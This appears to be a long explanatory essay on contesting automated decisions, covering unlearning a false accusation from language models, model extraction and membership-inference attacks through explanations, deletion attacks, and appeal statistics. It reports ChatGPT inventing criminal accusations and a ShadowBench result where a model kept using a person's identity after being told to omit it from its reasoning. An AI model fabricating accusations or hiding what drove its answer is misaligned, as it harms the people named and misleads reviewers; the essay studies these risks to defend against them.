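Velling's first problem is that she doesn't know what the model learned. *Confess What You Know* (2026) describes two mistakes she could make as a result. She may leave out something the model has memorised, which then stays in the model. She may also ask the developer to remove something the model never learned, such as her home address, and the attempt will damage the model.

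Suppose she sends the news article. The developer turns it into questions beginning with her name, such as "What is Nora Velling known for?", and trains the model not to mention theft. If the developer instead tries to remove everything connected with the name, the model may also lose facts about her bookkeeping business, which she wants customers to find, and about another Nora Velling. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) points out that suppressing an answer can still leave a trace of the person inside the model.

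The event needs separate treatment because people can ask about it without naming her. Questions such as "Who stole from the football club?" and "Why did the club change treasurers?" can still lead the model to identify her. The developer has to include such questions in the forget set and test the model with other wordings that are not in the set.

Other people's pages are the hardest part. The club's website correctly lists Velling as treasurer that year. A parent wrote on a blog that the treasurer took the money, but gave no name. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the first statement and 0.8 to the second. If the two are independent, together they still support linking her to the theft with a probability of 0.72, even if no trace of the news article remains. Lowering the probability of the blog's claim to 0.05 would reduce this to 0.045. Removing the club's statement would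 also work, but it is true, and the club may want people to find it.

Unlike an identity number, which nobody can deduce from a birthday, an accusation may be deducible from other information about a person. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, but also finds that "forgotten" private details can still be recovered from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. If a model invented the accusation, as ChatGPT apparently did in the Norwegian case, there is no source to remove, so a developer could only train the model not to produce it.

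An output filter handles some of these situations better and others worse.

| Situation | Unlearning | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks about Velling by name | Usually works, but may fail on repeated attempts | Works if the filter recognises the accusation |
| The answer says only "the treasurer" | Works if the blog's claim is in the forget set | A filter on her name misses it |
| The model finds the old article on the web | No protection | Can still block the answer |
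| Someone downloads the weights | The change is included | The filter is not |
| Someone asks about a namesake | May lose facts about them | A filter on the name blocks them too |
| A lender asks the model whether to approve her | May reduce the influence of the accusation | No protection |

The last row matters most for contesting a decision. If the model answers only "refuse", the filter has nothing to remove, but the accusation may still have affected the answer. A filter could even make her position worse by deleting the accusation from the reasons that she and a reviewer see. *ShadowBench* gives some reason to worry. The researchers took 50 indirect questions that a model had answered correctly and asked them again, telling it not to mention the target's name in its reasoning. It still got 63% right. A reviewer could check whether the accusation had an effect by rerunning Velling's application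 under an invented name.

For a chat product, the developer should probably filter out the accusation at once, because filtering is quick and easy to undo. Unlearning is worth attempting if others will download the model or use it to make decisions. The developer should then ask the same questions about invented treasurers, to measure how often the model accuses people who are absent from its training data.

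### What do developers do with erasure requests?

OpenAI has said in its privacy policy that the technical complexity of its models may prevent it from correcting an inaccuracy, in which case a person can ask it to remove their information from ChatGPT's output. This is close to a filter, since OpenAI does not promise to remove anything from the weights. The policy fits noyb's account of how OpenAI answered the complaint about a wrong date of birth.

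In the request form it introduced in 2023, OpenAI asked for prompts that made the model mention the person, and said it would weigh privacy against free expression and access to information. The prompts help staff reproduce the problem, but they limit the request to questions the person thought of trying, and Velling might never ask the model about the club.

Users saw a crude version of such a filter in late 2024, when ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as guilty in a bribery case he had helped expose. Another was David Mayer, a name many people share. OpenAI unblocked that name and said one of its tools had flagged it by mistake. The blocks reportedly did not apply to businesses that used the same models through OpenAI's programming interface. A person who wins a removal therefore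 has reason to ask which products it covers, because a lender or employer may be using a different one.

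## How can correction channels be abused?

A lender that answers what-if questions, accepts corrections and deletes records on request should expect some requests from people who want to copy its model, get a loan on false evidence or spy on other customers. Most defences against these abuses also make the channels slower or less informative for applicants with real mistakes to correct.

### Copying a model from its explanations

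A competitor or a fraudster can copy a model by submitting records and reading the answers, which is the same access a refused applicant gets. The competitor saves the cost of developing a model, and the fraudster can test applications on the copy in private. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained a substitute model on a target model's predictions and counterfactual explanations. According to *SoK*, a review of 25 attacks that use explanations (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), the substitute agreed with the original about 93% of the time on US census data after 1,000 queries.

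Simple models can be copied with far fewer queries. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that one counterfactual can reveal a whole linear model if the lender uses a smooth measure of distance, such as straight-line distance. Suppose the invented lender tells the applicant with a score of 0.2 that the nearest approved record has an income of 3.43, a debt of 0.81 and 1.17 years in the job. The changes from her own record, +0.43, −0.69 and +0.17, are in the same proportions as the weights 0.5, −0.8 and 0.2. The new record also lies exactly on the threshold, so she can predict the lender's decision on anyone with the same r.

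If the lender adds up absolute differences instead, each answer tends to change only one or two facts, so it reveals less. Otto and colleagues show that an attacker needs at most p + 1 counterfactuals for a model with p features, or four for the three named facts. If the advice includes a safety margin, the attacker also needs p + 1 ordinary predictions. Advice that changes few facts is therefore easier to follow and harder to exploit, but a limit of five queries per person still wouldn't protect a formula this short. The proofs assume the lender always returns the exact nearest record.

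Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, made exact copies of decision trees and random forests. Their software requests the nearest change within a chosen range of inputs that would alter the decision, splits the range at the boundary this reveals, and repeats until no boundaries are left. For decision trees, it needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier exact attack. A lender could refuse to let people restrict the range, but then an applicant couldn't ask what would happen if only her income changed.

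The network behind r is much harder to copy. One attack in Oksuz and colleagues' review took 2.5 million queries to build an image classifier that was 81% accurate, even though the service revealed how its output responded to every pixel. Five questions about an applicant's transactions would reveal very little of such a network. If copying were the only concern, the lender could answer such questions freely.

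### Who was in the training data?

Membership inference uses the same access to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. That information is sensitive if, for example, the lender trained the model on clients of a debt-counselling service. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) inferred membership from the distance between a record and its counterfactual. Models' predictions tend to be more confident for records in the training data, so those records often lie further from the threshold.

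Oksuz and colleagues report that, on one set of credit applications, the attack identified 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In several tests on other datasets, it did little better than guessing. The harm depends on whom the attacker tests. If the attacker tested 10,000 people and half were in the data, the attack would flag about 257 correctly and 50 wrongly. If only 100 were in the data, it would flag about 5 correctly and 99 wrongly.

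Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, found that counterfactuals raised the accuracy of another membership attack from 58% to 77% on a dataset of brainwave readings. They then trained the model with differential privacy, which is stricter when ε is smaller. With ε at 1, the attack's accuracy fell to 43%, but the model's own accuracy fell from 96% to 82%. With ε at 3, the model was 87% accurate, but the attack's accuracy was 79%, about the same as without differential privacy. The explanations probably contributed, because the software that produced them used the training records directly, and training the model privately does not protect that use.

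### Why privacy budgets limit questions

A person contesting a decision may need several queries to find the error, but each answer can reveal a little about the data behind it, and an attacker can combine answers. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) explains that privacy loss accumulates with every explanation. In the simplest accounting, the privacy losses (ε) of separate answers add up. The privacy budget, which limits this total, covers the whole dataset, so all applicants have to share it.

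Suppose each answer reports the share of 1,000 similar past customers who repaid. One customer can change that share by 0.1 percentage points, and a standard method hides the change by adding random noise of about 0.1/ε points, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

| Questions answered in total | ε per answer, if the budget is 1 | Typical noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 2 points |
| 5,000 (1,000 applicants with five each) | 0.0002 | 500 points |

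Tighter accounting would reduce the 500 points to a few tens of points, which is still too much for anyone to find an error.

Patel and colleagues use less of the privacy budget by reusing earlier explanations, since similar people should get similar ones. This presumably helps typical applicants more than a freelance translator with few people like her in the data. Another option is to train the model itself with differential privacy and compute explanations from the finished model alone. Oksuz and colleagues explain that further answers then cannot weaken the privacy guarantee for the training records. Huang and Grote accept a limit on queries in exchange for privacy, but a lender could avoid that limit by accepting a less accurate model. That might be a bad trade for unusual applicants, and it would not prevent people from copying the model.

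Explanations can also reveal private information about the person who receives them. If a letter says that debt contributed −1.2 to an applicant's score, anyone who knows the weight of −0.8 can work out that she owes €15,000. Limiting access to stored letters reduces this risk and places almost no burden on honest applicants.

### Gaming the rule

A loan applicant who knows the lender's rule can change the information it relies on without becoming more likely to repay. For example, she could pay off her bank loan with money borrowed from her brother, then use the new loan to pay him back.

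Huang and Grote warn that such manipulation may deepen inequality over time. Suppose 100 applicants have a score of 0.2, and 20 of them have relatives who can lend them €10,000 for a month. The lender approves those 20, who are no more likely to repay than the 80 it refuses. When defaults rise, the lender raises the threshold to 1.2. The relatives lend €12,500 instead, and the lender now refuses an honest applicant with a score of 1.1. Keeping the rule secret might not help her, because people who can pay an experienced adviser would still learn it.

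The lender could make the signal harder to fake by using average debt over six months. But someone who really did repay €10,000 from an inheritance a month ago would still have an average debt of 1.33, which gives a score of 0.33. She would have to wait another five months. Proving where the money came from would be quicker, though staff would need time to check the proof.

An applicant could try to game r by rewording her transaction text. *Cutpurse* (2026) cites evidence that explanations of which features mattered can make a model easier to evade as well as to copy. If a what-if tool let her edit the text freely, she might find harmless-looking changes that raise r, then ask her clients to label their payments accordingly. The lender could allow only edits that a document would support, such as relabelling a transfer as a client's retainer. That rule would also stop her from removing her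 pharmacy payments to test whether the network was penalising an illness.

### False corrections and mass appeals

A borrower disputing a debt he really owes, or a thief posing as a customer, can submit a false correction with only a dispute form and perhaps a forged letter. If a lender's language model reads corrections from a retrieval store, a false entry that nobody checked can affect every later decision that uses it.

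AI has made it easy to write persuasive appeals by the thousand. US credit reporting drew roughly 5.8 million complaints in 2025, but that total doesn't show how many were false or written with AI.

A high volume of appeals can harm people who appeal honestly. A hypothetical appeals office has 500 staff hours a month and receives 1,000 appeals, 300 of them justified, so each appeal gets 30 minutes. Then AI tools bring in another 4,000, of which 200 are justified, and the time per appeal falls to six minutes. The office installs a filter that rejects 90% of the unjustified appeals and 10% of the justified ones. This leaves 900 appeals with about 33 minutes each, but 50 people with a good case never reach a reviewer. They need a way to ask for a second look, which will take up some of the time the filter saved.

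Filtering out text that looks machine-written would be a poor defence. People who write badly, or in a second language, have good reason to use AI, and the evidence matters more than the prose. Near-identical appeals can also be justified. The 50 customers the lender marked as gamblers because of the board-game shop could all truthfully send the same complaint. The lender should group such appeals and check the shared claim once.

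### Deletion as an attack

Anyone with records in the training data can ask for their deletion, and a group that chooses the records carefully can damage the model. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) trained image classifiers on 25,000 photographs, reaching roughly 88% accuracy. They then removed 9,000 of the photographs in batches of 1,000, retraining after each batch.

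| Order of deletion | Accuracy after 9,000 deletions |
|---|---|
| Random | 83.2% |
| Most valuable photographs first, ranked once | 81.6% |
| Most valuable first, ranked again after each batch | 62.7% |

A photograph's value estimates how much it adds to accuracy, averaged over many possible training sets. The last attack is a worst case, because the attacker could see all the training data and every updated model, and could delete 36% of the records. When Cianfarani and Cohen used the approximate method SCRUB instead of retraining, the model lost much less accuracy, though this may be partly because SCRUB removed less of the deleted records' influence.

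Small groups of customers are easier to remove from a model's training data. Suppose the lender's data include 18 translators and 22 beekeepers, and an attacker can arrange 20 deletions. An attacker who knows these numbers will delete all the translators, leaving the model with no records of translators to learn from. An attacker who doesn't know them may choose the beekeepers and leave two records. In a simplified setting like this, Cianfarani and Cohen prove that knowing the full dataset can increase the expected damage by half.

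Coordinated deletion isn't necessarily abuse. In one example, a guild of romance authors votes to withdraw its members' books from a language model. A loss of accuracy isn't a fair reason for a lender to refuse valid deletion requests. The lender can test its model on small groups of applicants after each batch of deletions and send the affected applicants to a loan officer, though their decisions will take longer.

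*Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes deletion requests that distort a model's confidence but leave its predicted labels unchanged, so testing accuracy alone could miss the attack. If a lender sends only uncertain cases to a human, such an attack could keep a doubtful refusal from being reviewed.

### Comparing the model before and after

Deletion can also expose the record that someone wanted to remove. If four numbers average 3, and the remaining three average 2 after one is deleted, the deleted number must be 4 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 6. An attacker with access to a model from before and after the deletion can try to infer the deleted record in a similar way.

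In *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared attacks that try to expose deleted training data. On chest x-rays, an attack that queried only the original model was right 50% of the time about whether an image had been in the training data. The best attack that queried the model from both before and after the deletion was right 81% of the time, although it saw only the predicted labels. Another attack, which had access to the weights, rebuilt deleted x-rays that scored 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.50 for a method that used only the original model. The researchers had deleted the images by retraining from scratch, so even exact unlearning does not prevent these attacks.

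Removing some people's data from a model can reduce the privacy of others. After Qian and colleagues removed a random 10% of the training data, many of the remaining records became easier to identify as members of the training set. The defences they tested had limited effect.

The lender can make comparison harder by deleting records in large batches, so that the difference between two versions of the model reflects hundreds of people, but those people then wait longer for deletion. Batching can also expose the data of someone who saw no need to request deletion. In an example from Cianfarani and Cohen, Bob sees that a model doesn't repeat his personal data, so he makes no request before the deadline. The developer then processes everyone else's deletions and publishes the final weights, and the new model does repeat his data. A lender that works in batches should therefore keep accepting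 requests after each batch.

The lender also needs the old version of the model to rerun contested refusals. If applicants could send what-if queries to both versions, they would have the access needed for these attacks. It is safer for a reviewer to run the old version and tell the applicant the result.

### Keeping the channels open

The evidence that a lender asks for should depend on how much harm a false request could do.

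| Request | Harm if it is false | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Show me my file" | A thief sees her finances | Proof of identity |
| "Add this note" | Little, until someone relies on it | Proof of identity |
| "I have paid off this debt" | A loan she may be unable to repay | A letter that the lender confirms with the creditor |
| "Your model misreads this shop" | Wrong decisions about other customers | Receipts for her own case, and tests before any change to the rule |

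Identity checks also make query limits harder to evade. Oksuz and colleagues warn that attackers can spread their queries over many accounts, and that copying a model with few queries can look like normal use. Tying what-if queries to a real application makes both harder. But identity checks can also wrongly flag honest people. TransUnion, for example, doubted that a credit-report dispute from the accountant Rebecca Sheppard came from her. People who fail an automated check need another way to prove who they are, such as a video call or a visit to a branch.

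Rate limits should apply to what-if queries but not to evidence. A letter about a car loan reveals nothing about the training data, so the lender has no privacy reason to limit such letters. The lender could also allow more queries for a mortgage than for a small purchase, because wrongly refusing a mortgage does the applicant more harm.

A trusted intermediary could run tests too risky to offer to everyone. The case worker Huang and Grote propose could remove the pharmacy payments, try hundreds of other changes inside the lender's system, and tell the applicant only that the payments had lowered her score. An attacker would then see one result instead of hundreds. The applicant would have to wait for an appointment and trust someone else to choose the tests, so she should still be able to send her own evidence directly to the lender.

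## Do appeals reverse wrong decisions, and what makes them work?

An applicant can send the lender her own evidence, but even the best evidence won't get her the loan if the reviewer simply trusts the score or has no power to change the decision. Published appeal figures give some idea of how often reviewers change decisions, though they are easy to misread.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

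Medicare Advantage plans are private health insurance that the US government pays for, mainly for people over 65. Insurers require doctors to get approval before giving certain treatments. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

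KFF, a health-policy research group, later collected 2025 figures from the largest insurers in three programmes. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a reversal rate of 67% for Medicare Advantage. The figure covers only non-urgent requests to six insurers, so it doesn't necessarily mean that insurers became stricter.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets social media users complain to the platform about a moderation decision and then take the dispute to an independent body. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). For the second half of 2025, Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* puts the rate at 39.1% across the large platforms that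 disclosed outcomes. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%.

The share of moderation decisions that people appeal is harder to find out. TikTok received 15.4 million complaints in that half-year. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that TikTok's own report counts 259 million moderation actions taken on its own initiative, but that TikTok sent the EU's public database records of only 169 million. The appeal share is therefore about 6% or 9%, depending on which count is used, and some complaints may concern other kinds of decision.

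| Decisions | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, run by the government, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| TikTok in the EU, second half of 2025 | About 6–9% | 46.2% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, 2025 | Not in KFF's figures | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers, 2025 | Insurers need not report it | 47% |
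| Affordable Care Act marketplace, largest insurers, 2025 | Insurers need not report it | 43% |

TikTok's decisions are the most clearly automated. Software alone handled 91% of the actions in its database records, and in the first half of 2026 software made 94.1% of TikTok's EU removals without human review, according to Social Media Today. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no database records as fully automated. KFF notes that health insurers use AI to review some requests, but the figures don't separate those requests from the rest. These figures therefore don't show whether people win appeals more often against software than against staff.

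Britain's welfare department, DWP, uses machine learning in a more limited way, to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and staff then decide. They rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, saving less than £5 million, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, from the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reports that the model is about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud risk, but refers too many people aged 45 or over and too many non-UK nationals. These figures don't show how many of the rejected requests were honest, or how many people appealed.

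### What a reversal rate leaves out

The reversal rate is a poor measure of the error rate because people who appeal are not a random sample, though Maynard calls it the closest thing the DSA provides to a self-graded error rate. Suppose 100 of a lender's 1,000 refusals are wrong. Half of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, and so do 2% of the other 900. The lender gets 68 appeals, and a perfect reviewer reverses 50 of them, or 74%, although only 10% of the refusals were wrong. A careless reviewer who notices one mistake in five would reverse only 15% of the appeals, which would make the lender look more accurate.

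Appeals can, however, give a minimum for the number of mistakes. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, write it as

F ≥ (1 − ε)R

where F is the number of wrong decisions, R is the number of reversals, and ε is the share of reversals that don't reflect a genuine mistake. If most people with a good case stay silent, the minimum will be far below the truth, but it will still be a valid minimum.

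In Medicare Advantage, 11.5% of refusals were appealed and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded, so about 9.3% of all refusals were reversed. If every reversal corrected a mistake, between 9.3% and about 98% of refusals were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were wrong. Even the minimum is uncertain, because KFF points out that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked the required documents. If that explains half of the reversals, the minimum falls to 4.6%.

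Agarwal and colleagues exclude reversals based on new evidence, which they treat as new decisions. That makes sense for measuring how well a platform applies its own rules. But if a lender wrongly records an applicant's car loan as unpaid, the error harms her just as much whether the lender already had proof of payment or first received it with her appeal. A decision maker should therefore count reversals both with and without new evidence, and report them separately.

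The minimum can be enough to cast doubt on a company's claims. TikTok reported that its moderation systems had a precision of 97.6%, which would mean that 2.4% of the items they flagged did not break the rules. Users won about 7.1 million complaints, equal to 2.75% of the 259 million actions in TikTok's report. The two figures conflict unless about 13% of the reversals did not correct genuine mistakes or concerned other decisions. That is quite possible, since some complaints will have been about actions from earlier months, for example. Agarwal and colleagues' check requires reversals and decisions from the same group of cases. It also requires an accuracy target set in advance, which the DSA doesn't oblige platforms to set.

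A reversal rate can also be high because the original decision-maker failed to respond to the appeal. Maynard reports that independent dispute bodies ruled against platforms in 85.5% of the 7,770 cases they decided in the second half of 2025. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, reviews decisions by six platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that it ruled against platforms in 88% of its decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. But 72% of all its decisions were default rulings, made because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. When staff could examine the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

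Users with suspended accounts fared worst. More than 5,000 had disputes the centre could accept, but platforms supplied enough material for fewer than 150 rulings. The centre decided 35% of those in the user's favour. Its rulings don't bind the platforms, so a user can win by default and remain suspended. The centre doesn't get consistent information on whether platforms comply.

### Two failures in welfare

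In Australia's Robodebt scheme, people won appeals for years, but the errors that produced their debts continued. The scheme used only arithmetic, not a learned model. From 2016, the welfare agency Centrelink compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the income on their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't supply old payslips, software spread the income from the tax records evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year, and calculated a debt from the result.

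Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job and then claimed benefits. Averaging her pay over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have been earning while she was unemployed. She could dispute the resulting debt by finding payslips that might be several years old. She could also ask the agency for an internal review and then go to a tribunal.

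In March 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using the method. The tribunal didn't publish its rulings at that level, so other people with averaged debts could not easily learn about the decision. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a test case in the Federal Court. The judge who approved a later settlement put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

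Britain's tax authority, HMRC, made a different mistake in August 2025, when it began stopping Child Benefit for families whose travel records suggested they had moved abroad. Some of the records were airline bookings that nobody had used. One family had turned back because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. A 2024 pilot had also checked payroll data, which can show that a parent is still working in Britain, but HMRC removed that check from the early stages of the full scheme, according to Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*.

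HMRC suspended 23,794 claims. NAO's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* reports that by April 2026 HMRC had confirmed that 59% of the families were eligible. This is much closer to a true error rate than any of the appeal figures because it covers everyone whose payments stopped, not just those who complained.

But the families did complain, and HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants in the first rollout, according to NAO's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Unlike the Australian department, HMRC treated the complaints as evidence about the whole scheme, and it paused new enquiries to deal with the problems. It had automatically restored payments to about 40% of the eligible families by mid-November, but it couldn't tell the auditors how long families had waited on average. HMRC told Parliament that it had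 apologised and backdated the payments, but families had still spent weeks without the money.

### Do reviewers notice when a score is wrong?

Both agencies could have asked staff to check each case before acting. That would have prevented mistakes only if the staff had questioned what the computer showed them.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, each shown with a rating that supposedly came from AI. The researchers made some of these ratings wrong on purpose. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

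| Radiologists | AI rating correct | AI rating wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group usually gave a wrong rating when the AI's rating was wrong. If loan officers behave similarly, an applicant with a wrong score is unlikely to succeed at review, although the reviewer might well have approved her without seeing the score.

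Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault caused a risk-scoring tool to display some incorrect scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. One likely reason is that they had other information, such as the caller's account and the family's records, while the radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly read.

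Overriding a score does not always improve the decision. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) gave online recruits risk scores for criminal defendants. Even after seeing the scores, the recruits made less accurate predictions than the scores did, and they couldn't tell how accurate the scores were. Seeing the scores also raised their estimates of risk for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones. A lender should therefore check its reviewers' reversals for bias as well as their refusals.

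Seeing any answer first may be more of a problem than trusting computers. In experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), some of them with Dutch civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as having them decide before they saw it. In an experiment with 199 participants, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with simple explanations. They also disliked these designs the most, so reviewers with a long queue may resist them.

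Having colleagues check each other's work may not be enough to prevent wrong decisions. Agarwal and colleagues describe a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which sent a random 5–10% of draft decisions to an internal quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how many decisions a higher court later sent back.

A learned term like r is even harder for a reviewer to check. A loan officer can compare a debt figure with a bank letter, but has nothing to compare with an r of −0.3. The officer could instead read the bank transactions and the applicant's explanation of them, judge how reliable she is, and only then look at r.

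### What people want from an appeal

A review can be accurate and still seem unfair to the person affected. In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between review processes that differed in who did the review, how they did it and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. In a survey, they considered human review with participation the fairest option. Their reasons included dignity and being properly understood, but also a better chance of winning.

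Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested similar ideas on 267 people using an imagined loan application. Participants rated the procedure as fairer when they could contest the decision, and rated the information they got more highly when they were given explanations. Human oversight had no detectable effect. This need not contradict Lyons and colleagues, because overseeing a system is different from hearing one person's case. Participants may have cared little about a supervisor they would never speak to.

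An appeal doesn't always make a decision seem fairer, though. *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) compared several forms of appeal with no appeal in an online experiment on content moderation. None of the forms made the system seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or gave people a greater sense of control. Many participants used their appeals to object to automated moderation itself or to inconsistent rules, which a reviewer of one post can't change. In later workshops with communities that had had trouble with moderation, participants asked for better communication, more compassion and people like themselves among those who set the rules.

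The studies by Lyons, Yurrita and their colleagues used hypothetical decisions, so participants had no money at stake. The studies also measured opinions, and an applicant might be very satisfied with a friendly loan officer who always defers to the score. But letting applicants take part should improve accuracy too, because they often know things the reviewer doesn't. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals don't let users explain themselves or add supporting evidence. Meta denies breaking the law.

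### Do the design frameworks fit the evidence?

Alfrink and colleagues' framework recommends five features and six practices. The features are built-in safeguards, interactive control over decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. The practices for developers are setting safeguards in advance, inviting disagreement about data and modelling choices, checking quality during development, checking it again after launch, planning for risks, and accepting oversight by third parties.

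The practices fit the welfare failures well. A quality check that compared the full Child Benefit scheme with its pilot could have shown the effect of the missing payroll data. Robodebt is a harder case, because people could request a human review and an outside tribunal ruled against the method, but there was no obligation to apply one ruling to everyone else. Alfrink and colleagues mention using human corrections as feedback, but their framework lists the parts a system should have without specifying how well each must work. They present it as preliminary and in need of testing.

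One safeguard they suggest is a second automated system, run by someone else, with disagreements going to a person. This might catch a mistyped income, but two systems trained on similar customers could make the same mistake about the freelance translator.

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, try to measure contestability with a single number, the Contestability Assessment Score. The decision maker rates its own system on eight properties. The score is

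CAS = Σ λₚ · sₚ / sₚᵐᵃˣ

where sₚ is the rating for a property, sₚᵐᵃˣ is the highest possible rating and λₚ is a weight. The weights add up to 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the invented lender explains r only with approximate methods, lets every applicant appeal, never changes its model in response and audits its appeals internally. On four of the eight properties it would get these results:

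| Property | Weight | Rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.15 |
| Who can contest | 0.12 | 2 of 2 | 0.12 |
| Adapting after appeals | 0.10 | 0 of 2 | 0.00 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.05 |

The lender's total is 0.32 out of a possible 0.62. The table is useful for finding gaps, and the score of zero identifies the failure that did so much harm in Australia. But the lender would get the same total if its reviewers upheld every refusal, because none of the eight properties measures how often reviewers correct a wrong decision. Moreira and colleagues include a success rate for each group of people in their formal definition of contestability, but not in the score.

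The weights are also a matter of choice, because Moreira and colleagues rank the properties by priority and then select one of many sets of weights that fit the ranking. Under the published weights, a lender that has a fully explainable model but ignores its appeals would score 0.05 higher than an otherwise equal lender that explains its model only approximately but learns from every appeal. The lender that learns would instead score 0.04 higher with weights of 0.16 for explainability, 0.14 for each of the next three properties, 0.12 each for adapting and auditing, and 0.09 for each of the last two, which keep the properties in the same order.

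Moreira and colleagues' own example, a hospital system that reads chest x-rays, shows that the ratings can relate only loosely to real changes. The system's score rises from 0.551 to 0.927 after a package of improvements such as outside audits and wider access to logs. Of that rise, 0.15 comes from rating the system as inherently explainable, although nothing in the package replaces the neural network. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and may not work in every field. For now, the scale is better used as a checklist than as a grade, because they have not tested whether systems with higher scores correct more mistakes.

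### What a competent review needs

The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, and someone outside the organisation should be able to overrule the reviewer. In Medicare Advantage, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its own refusal. Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act marketplace have no automatic referral, and their insurers reverse fewer refusals. Government inspectors cited by KFF suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers look more carefully the first time. The programmes differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but automatic referral at least spares a sick or discouraged person a second appeal.

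In a fresh look, a reviewer who was not involved in the refusal records a judgment before seeing the score. The lender could show the reviewer the application, the transactions and the applicant's evidence, and reveal the score and r only after the judgment is recorded. A reviewer who then changed an approval to a refusal would have to say what in the case justified the change. This takes longer than glancing at a score, so a lender may want to reserve it for larger loans. It could still test the quicker reviews by including some old refusals that it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch.

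Time limits should depend on what the person loses by waiting. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, which might be tolerable for a deleted photograph, but a mortgage applicant who waits that long could lose the house. If the lender misses its deadline, the case should go to the outside reviewer and not count as a refusal. When a decision stops a benefit that someone already receives, the payments should normally continue until someone has checked the facts. Under this rule, HMRC would have kept paying about 9,600 families who turned out to be ineligible, and it might not have recovered all of that money, but about 13,700 eligible families would not have lost their payments.

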